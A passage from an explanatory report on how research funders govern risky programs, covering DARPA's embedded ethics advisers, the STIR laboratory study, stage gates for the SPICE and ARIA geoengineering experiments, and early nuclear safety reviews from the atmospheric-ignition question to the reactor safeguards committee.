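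That last question matters most, because answering it turns a discussion into a plan. For example, Crootof told Frazier and colleagues that a manager who thinks a useful device will be too expensive for most people can make its price one of the program's targets.

Even with a list to work from, people cannot foresee every consequence of a technology. Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, recalled in DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024) that the people who worked on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, foresaw online gaming but never imagined social media. She wanted programs to give policymakers enough information to choose a more nuanced response than accepting a technology as it is or banning it.

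Crootof knew the procedure could turn into paperwork, and said she would have failed if people held one conversation, filled in a worksheet and considered the matter closed. She wanted managers, engineers and assistants to keep raising such questions throughout a program.

The workload made that difficult. With about 50 new programs a year, a single scholar would have to assess nearly one a week, in addition to any work on existing programs. Outside advisers helped, but they needed training, and some of the work presumably required clearances.

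Success was also hard to define. Crootof told Frazier and colleagues that she regarded whole groups of programs as ELSI programs, including those that reduce waste or improve cybersecurity. One aimed to protect augmented-reality headsets from attackers who could make the wearer sick. It had started before Crootof arrived, and its manager had never thought of it as an ELSI program. These may all be good projects, but with such a broad label, an agency can report a lot of ELSI work without ever changing a dangerous design.

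DARPA meant to continue the post. It accepted applications for the 2025 scholar until June 3, 2024, and was interviewing candidates by July. The new scholar was due to start in January. Crootof hoped for successors in 2026 and 2027 as well.

In April 2025, the contractor Strategic Analysis, Inc. had an advertisement online for someone to help DARPA's ELSI Team design ELSI activities for existing programs. The agency therefore seems to have still wanted this work in early 2025, and not only from a visiting academic. But there is no clear public record of who held the scholar's post that year, or of whether the post or the team still existed in 2026.

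Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025) reported a March announcement that the Pentagon's research and engineering office was scrapping its social science research portfolio to save money and concentrate on military technology. The decision shows how vulnerable work like DARPA's ELSI effort can be, though that effort was separate and the announcement doesn't show that it was cut. DARPA can let a one-year post lapse by not advertising it again, and outsiders may not notice for some time.

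### Ethicists in the laboratory

The best comparative evidence on embedded advisers comes from ordinary research laboratories. Erik Fisher, of Arizona State University, ran the Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) project, which placed social scientists and humanities scholars in laboratories working on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. It produced 30 studies in 13 countries, each meant to last 12 weeks.

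The visitors brought a set of questions, which Fisher called a protocol, rather than a list of ethical topics. Whenever researchers faced a decision, the visitors asked what they were trying to do, what problems they had met, what they could do differently, and whom the work might affect. The laboratory was free to ignore anything that came out of these conversations.

Many scientists didn't think they had decisions to discuss. In *STIR*, Fisher and Guston (2012) quote a laboratory director who told one visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here." A participant in the same study later finished an exercise with the words "I guess this really is a decision!" Other scientists feared that the visitor had come to enforce unhelpful ideas about ethics.

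Visitors had to work to earn the scientists' trust. Shannon Conley, the political scientist who heard that denial, learned to carry out a standard method for copying DNA, and her skill at the bench made the geneticists more willing to talk. Another visitor took a graduate course in physics. A philosopher who attended only quarterly meetings would find it hard to earn the same trust.

Fisher reported that researchers came to think about their work in new ways in 93 percent of the 30 studies (28 studies). They discussed values more in 83 percent (25) and made practical changes to their procedures or the direction of their research in 66 percent (20).

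The visitors could decide how much to use the protocol, so Fisher could compare studies with different levels of use. In 22 studies they used it to structure their conversations, frequently in 11 and infrequently in the other 11. About 90 percent of these 22 studies recorded changes in research practice, including all 11 with frequent use. The eight studies in which visitors didn't use the protocol this way recorded no such changes.

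A result this lopsided is very unlikely to be luck. If the protocol made no difference and 20 of the 30 laboratories were going to change anyway, the chance that all eight without it would be among the ten that didn't change is about 1 in 130,000. The main worry is that nobody assigned the protocol at random. Visitors could probably use it more often in friendly laboratories, which were also more likely to change something. The visitors were also studying changes they were trying to encourage, and there was no comparison group of laboratories without a visitor.

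It is also unclear how many of the changes improved safety. Fisher's examples include a new approach to an experiment that had failed and a treatment process that became almost 15 hours shorter. These support the claim that reflection can help research progress, much as URSA's engineers found, but a faster process may be no safer.

Even so, the study is useful to program managers. Regular, structured questions about a decision someone is making that week seem to work much better than general talk about ethics. They are also cheap. CSPO's *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)* lists an initial grant of $540,000 over three years, or $27,000 for each of the 20 studies originally planned. DARPA could have paid for a proper randomized trial with a small fraction of what it spent on URSA's first contracts.

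### Do advisers lose their independence?

Critics of embedded advisers worry about capture, in which advisers gradually adopt the outlook of the people they are supposed to question. The advisers depend on the program for pay, information and future invitations. They get to know and like the engineers, and may start to raise only objections the engineers will accept. Meanwhile, the public hears that ethicists are involved and assumes somebody has approved the project.

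URSA gives this worry some support. The program got a flattering headline about ethics "from the start" in March 2019, when its teams had barely begun work and testing was planned for fiscal 2021. Most of what is publicly known about the advice comes from people who gave it or ran the program. DARPA also funded the research behind Daniels and Williams's article. These accounts may be accurate, but outsiders have little to check them against.

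DARPA's ASIMOV program, which aims to measure the ethical behavior of autonomous weapons, has its own advisory group on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). The New Republic reported that some philosophers were suspicious of the program's funding awards, whose recipients included the weapons makers RTX and Lockheed Martin. A philosopher from a losing team compared the awards to a headline in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, was less surprised because he thinks contractors set the ethical terms for their own weapons anyway.

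Defenders of embedded advisers reply that advisers can't change anything without access to the program. An outside critic couldn't have improved URSA's interface without seeing it, and by the time DARPA published the details, the engineers would have had good reasons to leave it alone. Crootof argues that advisers shouldn't act as the "fun police", because managers will discuss their problems openly with someone who is trying to improve the program.

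Advisers' access to a program is very useful for deciding how to build something, but much less useful for deciding whether to build it at all. Crootof writes that discovering harmful uses might "scuttle a program", but she names no program that ended this way. The opponents of Total Information Awareness had no access and did nothing to improve its privacy tools, but they persuaded Congress to cut off most of its money. An agency that wants a check on both decisions shouldn't expect the same person to provide it.

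Programs can give advisers some protection against capture without reducing their access. Someone other than the program manager could choose the advisers and decide whether to renew their contracts. Advisers could also have the right to take serious concerns to the agency's director and to publish a summary of their advice once secrecy rules allow it.

A written record would help most. Daniels and Williams propose that developers keep separate, plain-language documents on legal and ethical risks, like those they already produce for technical risks. These documents would be more useful if they also included the manager's reply to each recommendation, with a reason for every refusal. The leaders who approve the next phase could then see what the manager had turned down. URSA's panel already put its guidance in writing, so DARPA would only have had to require the manager to reply in writing.

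## Stage gates for outdoor climate experiments

A funder can make a research team wait by withholding money, whereas an ethics adviser can only try to persuade it. Two British programmes have used this power over research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset global warming. Both funded modeling and laboratory work from the start but withheld money for any outdoor test until the team had met conditions on safety, openness and public consultation.

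### SPICE, 2010–2013

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two because they throw material that reflects sunlight into the stratosphere. In 2010 Britain's research councils funded the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project (SPICE) to find out whether people could do the same on purpose. In one design, pumps on the ground would push reflective particles up a hose about 20 kilometers long, held up by a giant balloon.

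The engineers wanted to try a small version first. A balloon would lift a hose one kilometer above a disused airfield in Norfolk, and the hose would spray roughly two bathtubs of water while instruments recorded how it and the balloon moved in the wind. That much water could not have affected the climate, and the main physical danger was the same as with any large tethered balloon.

EPSRC, the engineering funder, still required the test to pass a stage gate because of the equipment's ultimate purpose. Phil Macnaghten, a social scientist, chaired the independent review panel. Its members had expertise in atmospheric science, engineering and social science, and one advised an environmental group.

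The panel applied five criteria. The team had to show that it had identified the test's risks and reduced them to an acceptable level, and that the test complied with the relevant regulations. The team also needed a plan for explaining the project clearly to the public. It had to describe the technology's possible future uses and effects, and arrange to keep reviewing them. Finally, it needed ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought.

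In June 2011 the panel decided that the team had met the criteria on risk and regulation but needed to do more work on the other three. A conventional safety review would have covered only risk and regulation, so it would have approved the balloon flight.

In September the team announced that the test would take place in October. The ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, then organized an open letter against the test, signed by more than 50 organizations. The research councils postponed the test for six months so that the team could do more of the consultation the panel had asked for. Because the delay followed both the panel's advice and the campaign, it is hard to know whether the advice alone would have led to it.

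Researchers led from Cardiff University discussed the balloon test with 32 members of the public in three workshops, each lasting a day and a half. Almost all of the participants were willing to let it go ahead, but very few were comfortable with ever using reflective particles in the stratosphere. Thirty-two people are too few to measure national opinion, but the workshops showed that people can accept a test while disliking the technology being tested. A reviewer who asks the public only about the test may therefore overestimate support for the technology.

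Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, canceled the test in May 2012, though the modeling and laboratory work continued. His main stated reasons were the lack of agreed rules for geoengineering experiments, in Britain or internationally, and a possible conflict of interest over a patent application. One of the project's engineers and an adviser at the workshop where SPICE began had applied to patent a similar delivery system before the research councils funded the project. Some of their colleagues learned of the application only later.

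The stage gate was not designed to find this conflict, because none of its five criteria covered who owned the technology or might profit from it. But the gate did help indirectly. If the panel had looked only at safety, the balloon would probably have flown in the autumn of 2011, and the argument about the patent would have come too late to affect the flight.

### ARIA's technical limits

Twelve years after Watson canceled the balloon test, ARIA invited proposals for a much larger programme. The programme has £56.8 million and 22 research teams, and five of its projects plan outdoor experiments, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*. The others rely on models, laboratories, social research or observations of nature. Watson leads one of these other teams, which flies drones through volcanic plumes.

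ARIA wrote in its September 2024 call for proposals (re-released in response to an information request; ARIA, 2026) that it had drawn lessons from earlier experiments that never took place. It planned to apply "stage-gates" before releasing money for any outdoor work. An experiment must stay within technical limits and undergo local consultation, an independent assessment and a review by an outside committee before the chief executive makes a public decision.

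An experiment must first meet technical limits. It must be small, its effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and it must not release toxic materials. The largest disturbance of the air ARIA would consider is 10 kilometers wide and lasts 24 hours, and it expects teams to start well below that. ARIA derived these upper limits from weather research. British weather systems are about 1,000 kilometers across, and modeling suggests that even a very large disturbance 10 kilometers wide would not noticeably change them. ARIA compares these limits to the clouds that form behind ships, which are often about 10 kilometers wide and fade within roughly 20 hours.

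ARIA also wants experiments to be large enough that researchers can statistically distinguish their effects from natural variation, since a smaller test would disturb people and wildlife without producing useful results. It therefore asks for the smallest test that could give a reliable answer, with a disturbance no greater than nature or some harmless human activity already produces.

The call includes a simple equation for the average temperature of the Earth's surface:

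T = [S(1 − α) / 2σ(2 − ε)]^(1/4)

S is the strength of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and α is the share the planet reflects. ε describes how strongly the atmosphere absorbs and re-emits heat, and σ is a physical constant. With typical values the equation gives about 15°C, and raising α from 30 to 31 percent lowers the temperature by about 1°C. To qualify, a project had to study a way of changing S, α or ε, or the consequences of doing so.

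The first project to reach the gate, Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi), works on albedo (α), the fraction of sunlight a surface reflects. Ice reflects far more sunlight than open water, so ice that lasts longer into the summer keeps the sea cooler. Sea ice normally grows from below, and its growth slows as it thickens because the ice insulates the water from the cold air. The RASi teams drill through the ice in winter and pump seawater onto the top, where it freezes quickly. Ice road builders use the same method.

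Shaun Fitzgerald of the University of Cambridge leads the project, which has £9.9 million in funding over 42 months, according to ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASI)*. Two private companies do the work on the ice in Nunavut, northern Canada. Real Ice works near Cambridge Bay and Arctic Reflections near Qikiqtarjuaq.

ARIA's equation implies that these tests could have very little direct effect on the climate. Real Ice planned to thicken about 0.25 square kilometers of ice in its first winter with ARIA's money. If this patch reflected 90 percent of the sunlight all year, instead of the 10 percent that open water reflects, the Earth would cool by about 40 billionths of a degree. The actual cooling would be smaller because the Arctic sun is weak. The serious questions about RASi therefore concern local wildlife, the consent of the people who live there, and where the research might lead.

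RASi can't meet the 24-hour limit, because the ice is meant to last into the summer, so it relies on the other option, that its effects be fully reversible. Arctic Reflections argues that the thickened ice will melt in the summer and leave no lasting change, which is probably true of a patch this small. But nobody can switch the effect off in March if something goes wrong. ARIA's 2024 call was more precise. It accepted effects that faded within hours, that a team could confine to one place with very high certainty, or that a team could turn off on demand. RASi fits the second description. "Fully reversible" covers both effects that somebody can stop and effects that eventually stop by themselves, and the difference could matter a great deal in a larger experiment.

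### Asking the people who live nearby

Before ARIA will consider an outdoor experiment, the team has to identify and contact everyone it might affect. ARIA then pays for meetings at which local people can help design the experiment. ARIA promises in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that the experiment will go on hold if the consultation is inadequate or local support is too weak. The agency sets no figure for how much support is enough.

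In Qikiqtarjuaq, a community of about 600 people, the consultation changed the plan. Arctic Reflections had proposed two possible areas for its test. On September 10, 2025, it met the local government and the Hunters and Trappers Organization, which represents Inuit hunters, and they agreed on a third area where the work was less likely to disturb wildlife. ARIA attributes the move to advice from elders and hunters about where seals give birth. Arctic Reflections also agreed to choose the exact spot with the hunters just before starting.

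Real Ice chose its site, about seven kilometers from Cambridge Bay, with the hunters' organization there, which wrote a letter of support in November 2025. Members of the organization also work as guides for the project. This lets local people watch the work closely and gives them some influence over it, but it may also make the organization more reluctant to end the project. Kyle Weese, an Inuit guide with Real Ice, defended the experiment to *The Guardian* as an attempt to help the environment (Mongabay, *In the Canadian Arctic, an experiment aims to stabilize thinning sea ice*, 2026). Mongabay asked the hunters' organization for its view but had not received an answer by publication.

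### How independent was the assessment?

In its 2024 call, ARIA promised that experts independent of the team would assess the risks of every outdoor experiment, and that it would publish their findings before the experiment began. RASi met these requirements rather loosely.

For Real Ice, ARIA relied on the Nunavut Impact Review Board, a public body that screens projects for environmental and social harm. The board examined the company's plans in October 2023, recommended 32 conditions and decided that a full review was unnecessary. In August 2025 the territory's planning commission exempted the coming season from a new screening, saying the general scope of the work had not changed. The board is independent and knows Nunavut better than a London consultant would. But it made its judgment before ARIA had invited proposals, when the project was a small local study rather than the first step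 in a three-winter program with tests of up to one square kilometer.

For the other site, ARIA released an environmental impact assessment that Arctic Reflections had written of its own test. The company concluded that the test would take place during "a period of low biological activity" and predicted no significant harm. But in an annex it noted that Arctic cod, an important food for seals, spawn mostly in January and February, and the test was due in February. The company replied that the known spawning grounds are elsewhere. That may well be right, but an independent assessor would have had less reason to leave the point in an annex.

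ARIA's published procedure also calls for a legal assessment before the committee and the chief executive review the plans. For Real Ice, the Canadian law firm Willms & Shier delivered its memorandum on December 23, 2025, five days after the chief executive had approved the funding on condition that someone carry out such an assessment.

The lawyers concluded that Real Ice had the permits it needed, but they found that a wrong file number in its research license tied the company to the conditions for a different project, on South Baffin Island. They also pointed out that Real Ice had to notify Canada's transport department before leaving instruments in navigable waters. These errors were small and easy to fix, and they show the value of having someone outside the project read the paperwork.

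The legal check could not settle the harder question of consent. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls for Indigenous peoples' "free, prior and informed consent" to certain decisions that affect them. The lawyers explained that nobody had yet interpreted this as a right of veto in Canada. A project could therefore satisfy Canadian law by consulting people properly, even if some of them refused consent.

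### The oversight committee

ARIA's independent oversight committee reviews each experiment after the programme's own staff do. It considers whether the science is worth an outdoor test, whether the design keeps risks low enough, whether local people have had a real say, and whether the team has thought about the wider effects on society. Its members include climate scientists, lawyers and specialists in how governments control new technology. Jack Stilgoe, who helped develop the responsible innovation framework that the research councils now use, is a member, as is Shuchi Talati, who co-chaired the advisory committee for a Harvard geoengineering experiment that never took place.

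The committee has somewhat more power than a normal advisory group. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling Programme oversight and governance* lets it refuse a plan on first review, and the team must then revise and resubmit it. If the committee is still dissatisfied, it can only recommend that ARIA withhold the funding. It can therefore delay an experiment on its own authority but can't end one, which is consistent with what Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive, told members of Parliament in September 2025.

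ARIA's leaders chose the first members and appointed them for the programme's full five years. The members receive £575 a day for about one day a month, whatever they recommend. These terms protect them from losing the work over an unwelcome opinion, although the agency they advise selected them.

Experts with no connection to such a small field are hard to find. Piers Forster, the climate scientist who chaired the committee during the RASi review, works at the University of Leeds, which receives money from the programme. He took no part in the proposals or the funding decisions. In January 2026 ARIA (2026) also disclosed that Stardust Solutions, a company, had agreed in late 2025 to pay for research at his centre on technology for reflecting sunlight, including some of his own time. The contract does not cover sea ice, and it allows the researchers to publish good or bad results. Still,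 a committee that judges whether geoengineering research is responsible would be more convincing if its chair had no income from a company in the field.

### The letters of December 2025

On December 9, 2025, less than four weeks after the date on Real Ice's application, the ARIA Oversight Committee (2025) recommended that Gur approve the experiments, with two conditions. ARIA had to confirm that the teams had followed all relevant laws, including those on Indigenous rights, because the committee doesn't check legal compliance itself. The teams also had to keep consulting local communities.

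The committee then considered the tests' implications beyond the two sites. It accepted that the tests were small and resembled earlier work that local bodies had approved. But these were the first experiments to reach the gate in what it called the largest disclosed public funding for climate cooling so far, and other researchers might copy how ARIA handled them. The committee also quoted the participants' ambitions. Real Ice wants to "prove and scale" ways of preserving Arctic sea ice, and Fitzgerald's center at Cambridge promotes climate repair projects that could be rolled out at scale within five to ten years.

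If the technology were used more widely, it would affect Inuit far beyond two villages. The committee therefore wanted ARIA to make its "best effort" to obtain consent from two larger bodies, the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit across the Arctic, and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represents those in Canada. Until then, ARIA and the project's leaders had contacted people connected with these bodies only by email and in informal conversations. The committee asked ARIA to approach the two bodies at least as formally as it approaches national governments, and to record every attempt. It suggested that ARIA could consider postponing the experiments if it had not obtained consent by their planned start.

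In his December 18 reply, recorded in ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), Gur approved the funding and turned most of the committee's advice into conditions or instructions. He ordered the independent legal check, and a review of the experiments if the check found serious problems. Before starting, the teams had to tell local people how they would obtain consent, handle dissent and recognize a withdrawal of consent.

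He was more cautious about the larger Inuit bodies. He was satisfied that Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq had consented, and he wanted ARIA to work toward the larger bodies' consent "over time". His staff were to make their very best efforts to consult these bodies before the experiments began. He did not respond to the suggestion to postpone.

ARIA promises to explain any decision that departs from the committee's advice. Strictly speaking, Gur had not departed from it, because the committee had said only that ARIA "could consider" a delay. A chief executive can easily pass over such a mild suggestion, and if the committee wanted an answer, it should have made the delay a condition. There was also little time for consultation, because Real Ice was due to begin in mid-January, about four weeks after Gur's letter, with Christmas in between.

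Even so, this gate is much easier to judge than most government decisions, because anyone can use the published letters to compare what the committee asked for with what Gur ordered.

### What happened in 2026

Mark Symes, the programme director, announced the approval on January 8, 2026 and linked to both letters. Symes (2026) wrote in *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASI)* that Real Ice already had its permit but Arctic Reflections was still waiting for one. Real Ice began work that month, and ARIA later confirmed that Arctic Reflections had received its permit. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026), an April report on the whole programme, does not mention the Inuit Circumpolar Council or Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami.

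The pumping seems to have worked. The Centre for Climate Repair's *New paper* (2026) reports that the pumping made the ice up to 32 centimeters thicker than untreated ice during the winter before ARIA's approval. Real Ice's chief executive, Andrea Ceccolini, told Mongabay that the difference was 50 centimeters at the end of May 2026 and that the treated ice was also far more reflective.

ARIA's other outdoor experiments are moving more slowly. It is supporting an Australian team that sprays seawater over the Great Barrier Reef to brighten clouds and already had a site and local relationships from earlier work. A similar British experiment won't start before 2028. Another British team hopes to put an electric charge into a patch of fog the size of a football field in the winter of 2027, if ARIA approves. Another project would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a glider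 and bring all of it back. As of April 2026, none of the last three projects had a confirmed site.

ARIA had announced no refusals by then, but its rules would not have required it to announce one. It publishes the committee's advice on an approved experiment before the experiment begins, but publishes the advice on a refused one only at the end of the project, which could be years later. This spares a team some embarrassment while it looks for another approach, but outsiders see the approvals first and can't tell whether the gate ever stops an experiment. ARIA could easily fix this by publishing refusals on the same schedule as approvals.

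Although ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, separate regulations give the public the right to request environmental information from it. In January 2026 someone used them to request the programme's correspondence on outdoor experiments. ARIA refused in February, calculating that it would need 3,115 hours to read the 74,764 search results.

That figure is inflated because ARIA added together the results of 13 overlapping searches, so a document that mentioned both "outdoor experiments" and "approval" counted at least twice. One search was for any document containing the words "legal" and "assessment", whether or not it concerned the climate. The request was still very broad, and ARIA had already sent the same person 1,020 pages in response to another request. In April it released the Arctic assessments in response to a narrower request.

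### The fear of making geoengineering normal

Many opponents of these experiments accept that a balloon full of water or a patch of thicker ice would do little harm in itself. They worry that each test makes the next one seem more ordinary, and that the research creates companies and careers that depend on its continuing. Politicians may also feel less pressure to cut emissions if a cheaper remedy seems to be on the way. If a stage gate covers only one test at a time, reviewers could approve every step toward large-scale use without anyone deciding that large-scale use was a good idea.

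In *Arctic Geoengineering False Solutions*, the Indigenous Environmental Network urges a major Arctic conference to stop giving Arctic geoengineering projects a platform. According to the Belfer Center's *Arctic Governance, Geopolitics, and Security*, the Inuit Circumpolar Council fears that "exploitative colonial dynamics will be reproduced" in the rush for quick answers. In a 2025 review, polar scientists called geoengineering in polar regions environmentally dangerous and argued that nobody could thicken sea ice on a useful scale or fast enough to matter.

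RASi gives the opponents some evidence. ARIA has no current plans to expand the experiments and will not fund large-scale use. But Ceccolini told Mongabay that Real Ice hopes to scale up if the method proves viable and safe, perhaps with underwater drones. The idea comes from a 2017 proposal by the astrophysicist Steven Desch, now an adviser to Real Ice, to cover the Arctic with millions of wind-powered pumps. Desch estimated the cost at $500 billion, according to Ceccolini. ARIA controls only its own money, so it can't prevent someone else from paying for the next stage if its tests succeed.

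Patents could strengthen the commercial pressure, as SPICE's organizers discovered. ARIA's 2024 call did much to prevent this by barring teams, by default, from patenting anything they invented with the programme's money. The pledge that teams eventually signed is weaker, because it lets them file patents as long as anyone can use them free of charge for research. This keeps the science open but leaves a company with more to gain from the technology's success than the original rule would have.

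Symes answers the opponents that current policies put the world on course for at least 2.8°C of warming, and that a desperate government or a private company might use geoengineering whether or not anyone has studied it. He would rather they knew what it does. Research can also rule out an approach, which ARIA lists as one of the successes it hopes for. The ARIA Oversight Committee argues similarly in *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025) that any decision to develop, use or ban these methods should rest on as much information as possible.

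Fitzgerald compares the work to clinical trials, in which researchers test a promising drug carefully because it might have side effects. The comparison is helpful, but a drug company that finishes its trials has to apply to a regulator that can refuse approval, and geoengineering has no such regulator. ARIA's *Who decides?* (November 2026) acknowledged that there was still no agreement on who would decide whether to use these methods, or on what terms.

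The same article contains evidence that weakens ARIA's case. The agency funded two studies, led by the Centre for Future Generations, of how decisions about using climate cooling might play out. Politics, strategic rivalry and national sovereignty tended to drive the negotiations, and negotiators often overlooked scientific experts. If real governments behave like that, better evidence will restrain them less than Symes hopes, and research is less likely to lead to a well-informed choice. Ignorance wouldn't be safer, though, because governments that overlook scientists could also act without any research.

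On balance, ARIA has the better argument for tests this small, provided it can stop research on an approach. It currently uses its gates to decide whether a particular experiment is acceptable, but doesn't specify what result would end research on an approach. ARIA already makes each team publish its hypotheses and targets, so it could also make the team publish in advance the findings that would lead the team to abandon its approach, such as a certain amount of damage to the microbes in the ice.

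Local consultation can't settle whether Britain should pay for this research, since people in Qikiqtarjuaq can speak only for themselves. That question is better suited to a national discussion. The Natural Environment Research Council, part of UKRI, has commissioned a public dialogue on geoengineering research, and Stilgoe chairs the committee overseeing it.

### How these gates differ from go/no-go milestones

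ARIA also sets ordinary performance milestones for the same teams. It negotiates measurable targets with each team and may hire outsiders to verify the results. If a team misses its targets, ARIA may wind down its funding or steer it in a new direction. These milestones work much like DARPA's go/no-go milestones and are meant to stop ARIA from wasting money on ideas that fail.

An experiment can easily meet its performance targets and still be unacceptable. If RASi's milestone had been to make the ice 30 centimeters thicker, Real Ice would have passed comfortably in 2026, on Ceccolini's figures. ARIA would not have known from that result whether the pumping had harmed the life in and under the ice, or whether the people of Cambridge Bay still consented. SPICE's balloon might likewise have met every engineering target while the questions about its purpose and patent remained unanswered.

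A funder usually checks a performance milestone after a phase of work, when there are results to measure, but a safety gate has to come before the risky step, so reviewers must rely on predictions and on the team's description of its plans. The oversight committee acknowledged this when it wrote that it trusted the information from the RASi teams to be complete and true.

Performance targets are easier to enforce than safety gates. Two people can drill through the ice and agree on its thickness, but they may disagree about whether consultation was "meaningful" or local support "sufficient". A manager who wants the project to continue can usually interpret such words generously. Who the judges are, and whether they publish their reasons, therefore matters much more for a safety gate than for a performance milestone.

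Some safety conditions can be as definite as performance targets. Arctic Reflections committed to stopping all work if a polar bear came near, and ARIA's ban on toxic releases is similarly clear. Consent is harder to measure, but a funder can still require, as Gur did, a dated record of who agreed, who objected and how the team responded to the objections.

When a project meets a performance milestone, its next safety gate should also become stricter. Ice thickening seems to work, which gives the teams a reason to move to larger areas, where the ecological risks are greater and opponents' fears about scale are more realistic. Linternaute's *Regeler l'Arctique pour sauver la planète* reported on November 27, 2026 that the ice-thickening work was about to resume. Gur's letter covered only the experiments from January to the summer of 2026, so a second winter would be a natural time for ARIA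 and its committee to revisit the question of wider Inuit consent.

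## Independent safety boards in nuclear and space programs

Reviewers of bombs, reactors and spacecraft deal with hazards that can kill people immediately, and they usually work under pressure from a war, an investor or a president's deadline. Thickening ice is slow, and a reviewer who misjudges one small test probably won't cause serious harm.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The White House now compares Genesis with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, raised the possibility that an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with each other. If the reactions heated the surrounding air enough, they might spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's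 leaders, who thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a colleague at the Los Alamos laboratory. Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics there, recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest" (quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314). The physicists had settled the question to their own satisfaction before the first test in July 1945, but the fullest surviving account, report LA-602 by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946.

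Their argument compares two rates. Hot air gains energy when nuclei collide and react, and loses it mainly when electrons swerve past nuclei and give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. Both processes need two particles to meet, so both rates grow with the square of the air's density, n. At temperature T:

gain = n² × g(T)

loss = n² × l(T)

safety factor = loss ÷ gain = l(T) ÷ g(T)

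The density cancels out, so the safety factor depends only on the temperature. If the safety factor is above 1, the heated air cools and the reaction dies out. Nitrogen's large electric charge helps the air cool because the radiation grows with the square of the charge. An electron passing a nitrogen nucleus, which has a charge of 7, radiates about 49 times as much as one passing a hydrogen nucleus.

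Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that all the energy released would stay where it was produced. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1, with a minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

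The safety margin was a factor of 1.6, so that part of the argument would have failed if nitrogen had reacted 60 percent more readily than the physicists assumed. But they had good reason to think their assumption was far too high, because the nearest measurements, of neutrons striking nitrogen, peaked at about a sixteenth of the value they used. They also expected a second effect to stop a very large fireball, as its electrons lost energy to the light inside it.

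A year after the bomb had been used in war, the three physicists noted that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred meters could still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. They also thought further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking.

The Manhattan Project's study of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere was good work, and its conclusion was correct. However, the project was reviewing its own safety. Edward Teller raised the danger, chose the person to study it and signed the report, while secrecy kept outside physicists from checking the calculation. The project could have asked a second team with security clearances to do its own analysis without seeing the first team's answer.

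The Castle Bravo test of 1954 later showed why a second team might be worth having. Physicists at Los Alamos expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. They were among the best physicists in the world, but they had all missed a reaction that made this lithium contribute a great deal. The explosion reached 15 million tons, and fallout landed on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

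### The reactor committee

After the war, the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the bomb project and also began to develop nuclear power. In 1947 it set up a committee of outside experts on reactor safety, with Teller as chairman. In 1950 the committee proposed a simple rule for how far a reactor should be from the public:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts of heat)

A small research reactor producing 1,000 kilowatts needed a buffer of about a third of a mile. A modern power reactor, at 3 million kilowatts, would need about 17 miles, which would rule out most sites near cities. Engineers therefore looked for a substitute for distance. General Electric addressed concerns about people near its planned submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, by putting the reactor inside a steel sphere 225 feet across. Containment buildings later became standard for American power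 reactors.

The committee had no power to forbid a reactor, but it had influenced reactor design. Before engineers had settled the design, it set a condition they could meet in more than one way. In July 1953, the AEC merged it with a second committee, on reactor sites, to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to the NRC, which succeeded the AEC as nuclear regulator.

### The Fermi dispute

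The committee's lack of power mattered more when the AEC wanted a particular reactor. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi-1 about 30 miles from Detroit. It would be a sodium-cooled fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted a few months earlier.

In June 1956 the committee told the AEC that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC kept the report to itself. Senator Clinton Anderson, who led Congress's committee on atomic energy, learned of it through one of the AEC's own commissioners, but the AEC would give his committee a copy only if the report stayed confidential. In August the AEC issued a construction permit anyway, on the condition that the companies resolve the safety questions before the reactor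 could operate.

The AEC's case was reasonable, since a construction permit doesn't authorize a company to run a reactor, and research during construction might have answered the committee's questions. But the AEC was responsible for promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it, and it would find it much harder to refuse the companies a license once they had spent their money. The AEC also withheld the report, which prevented the people of Detroit from judging whether it had weighed the risk fairly.

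In *Nuclear News*, Nourbakhsh (2023) attributes the committee's new legal status partly to this dispute. In 1957 Anderson used the Price-Anderson bill, which limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, to change how the AEC reviewed reactors. The law required the committee to review every application for a power reactor and to put its report on the public record, except for classified material. According to the NRC, the law also required a public hearing in each case.

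Congress did not give the reactor committee a veto, and the commissioners still appointed its members. But they could no longer overrule the committee in secret, and no future AEC could abolish it without going back to Congress. ARIA's oversight committee also has no veto over experiments and can only advise.

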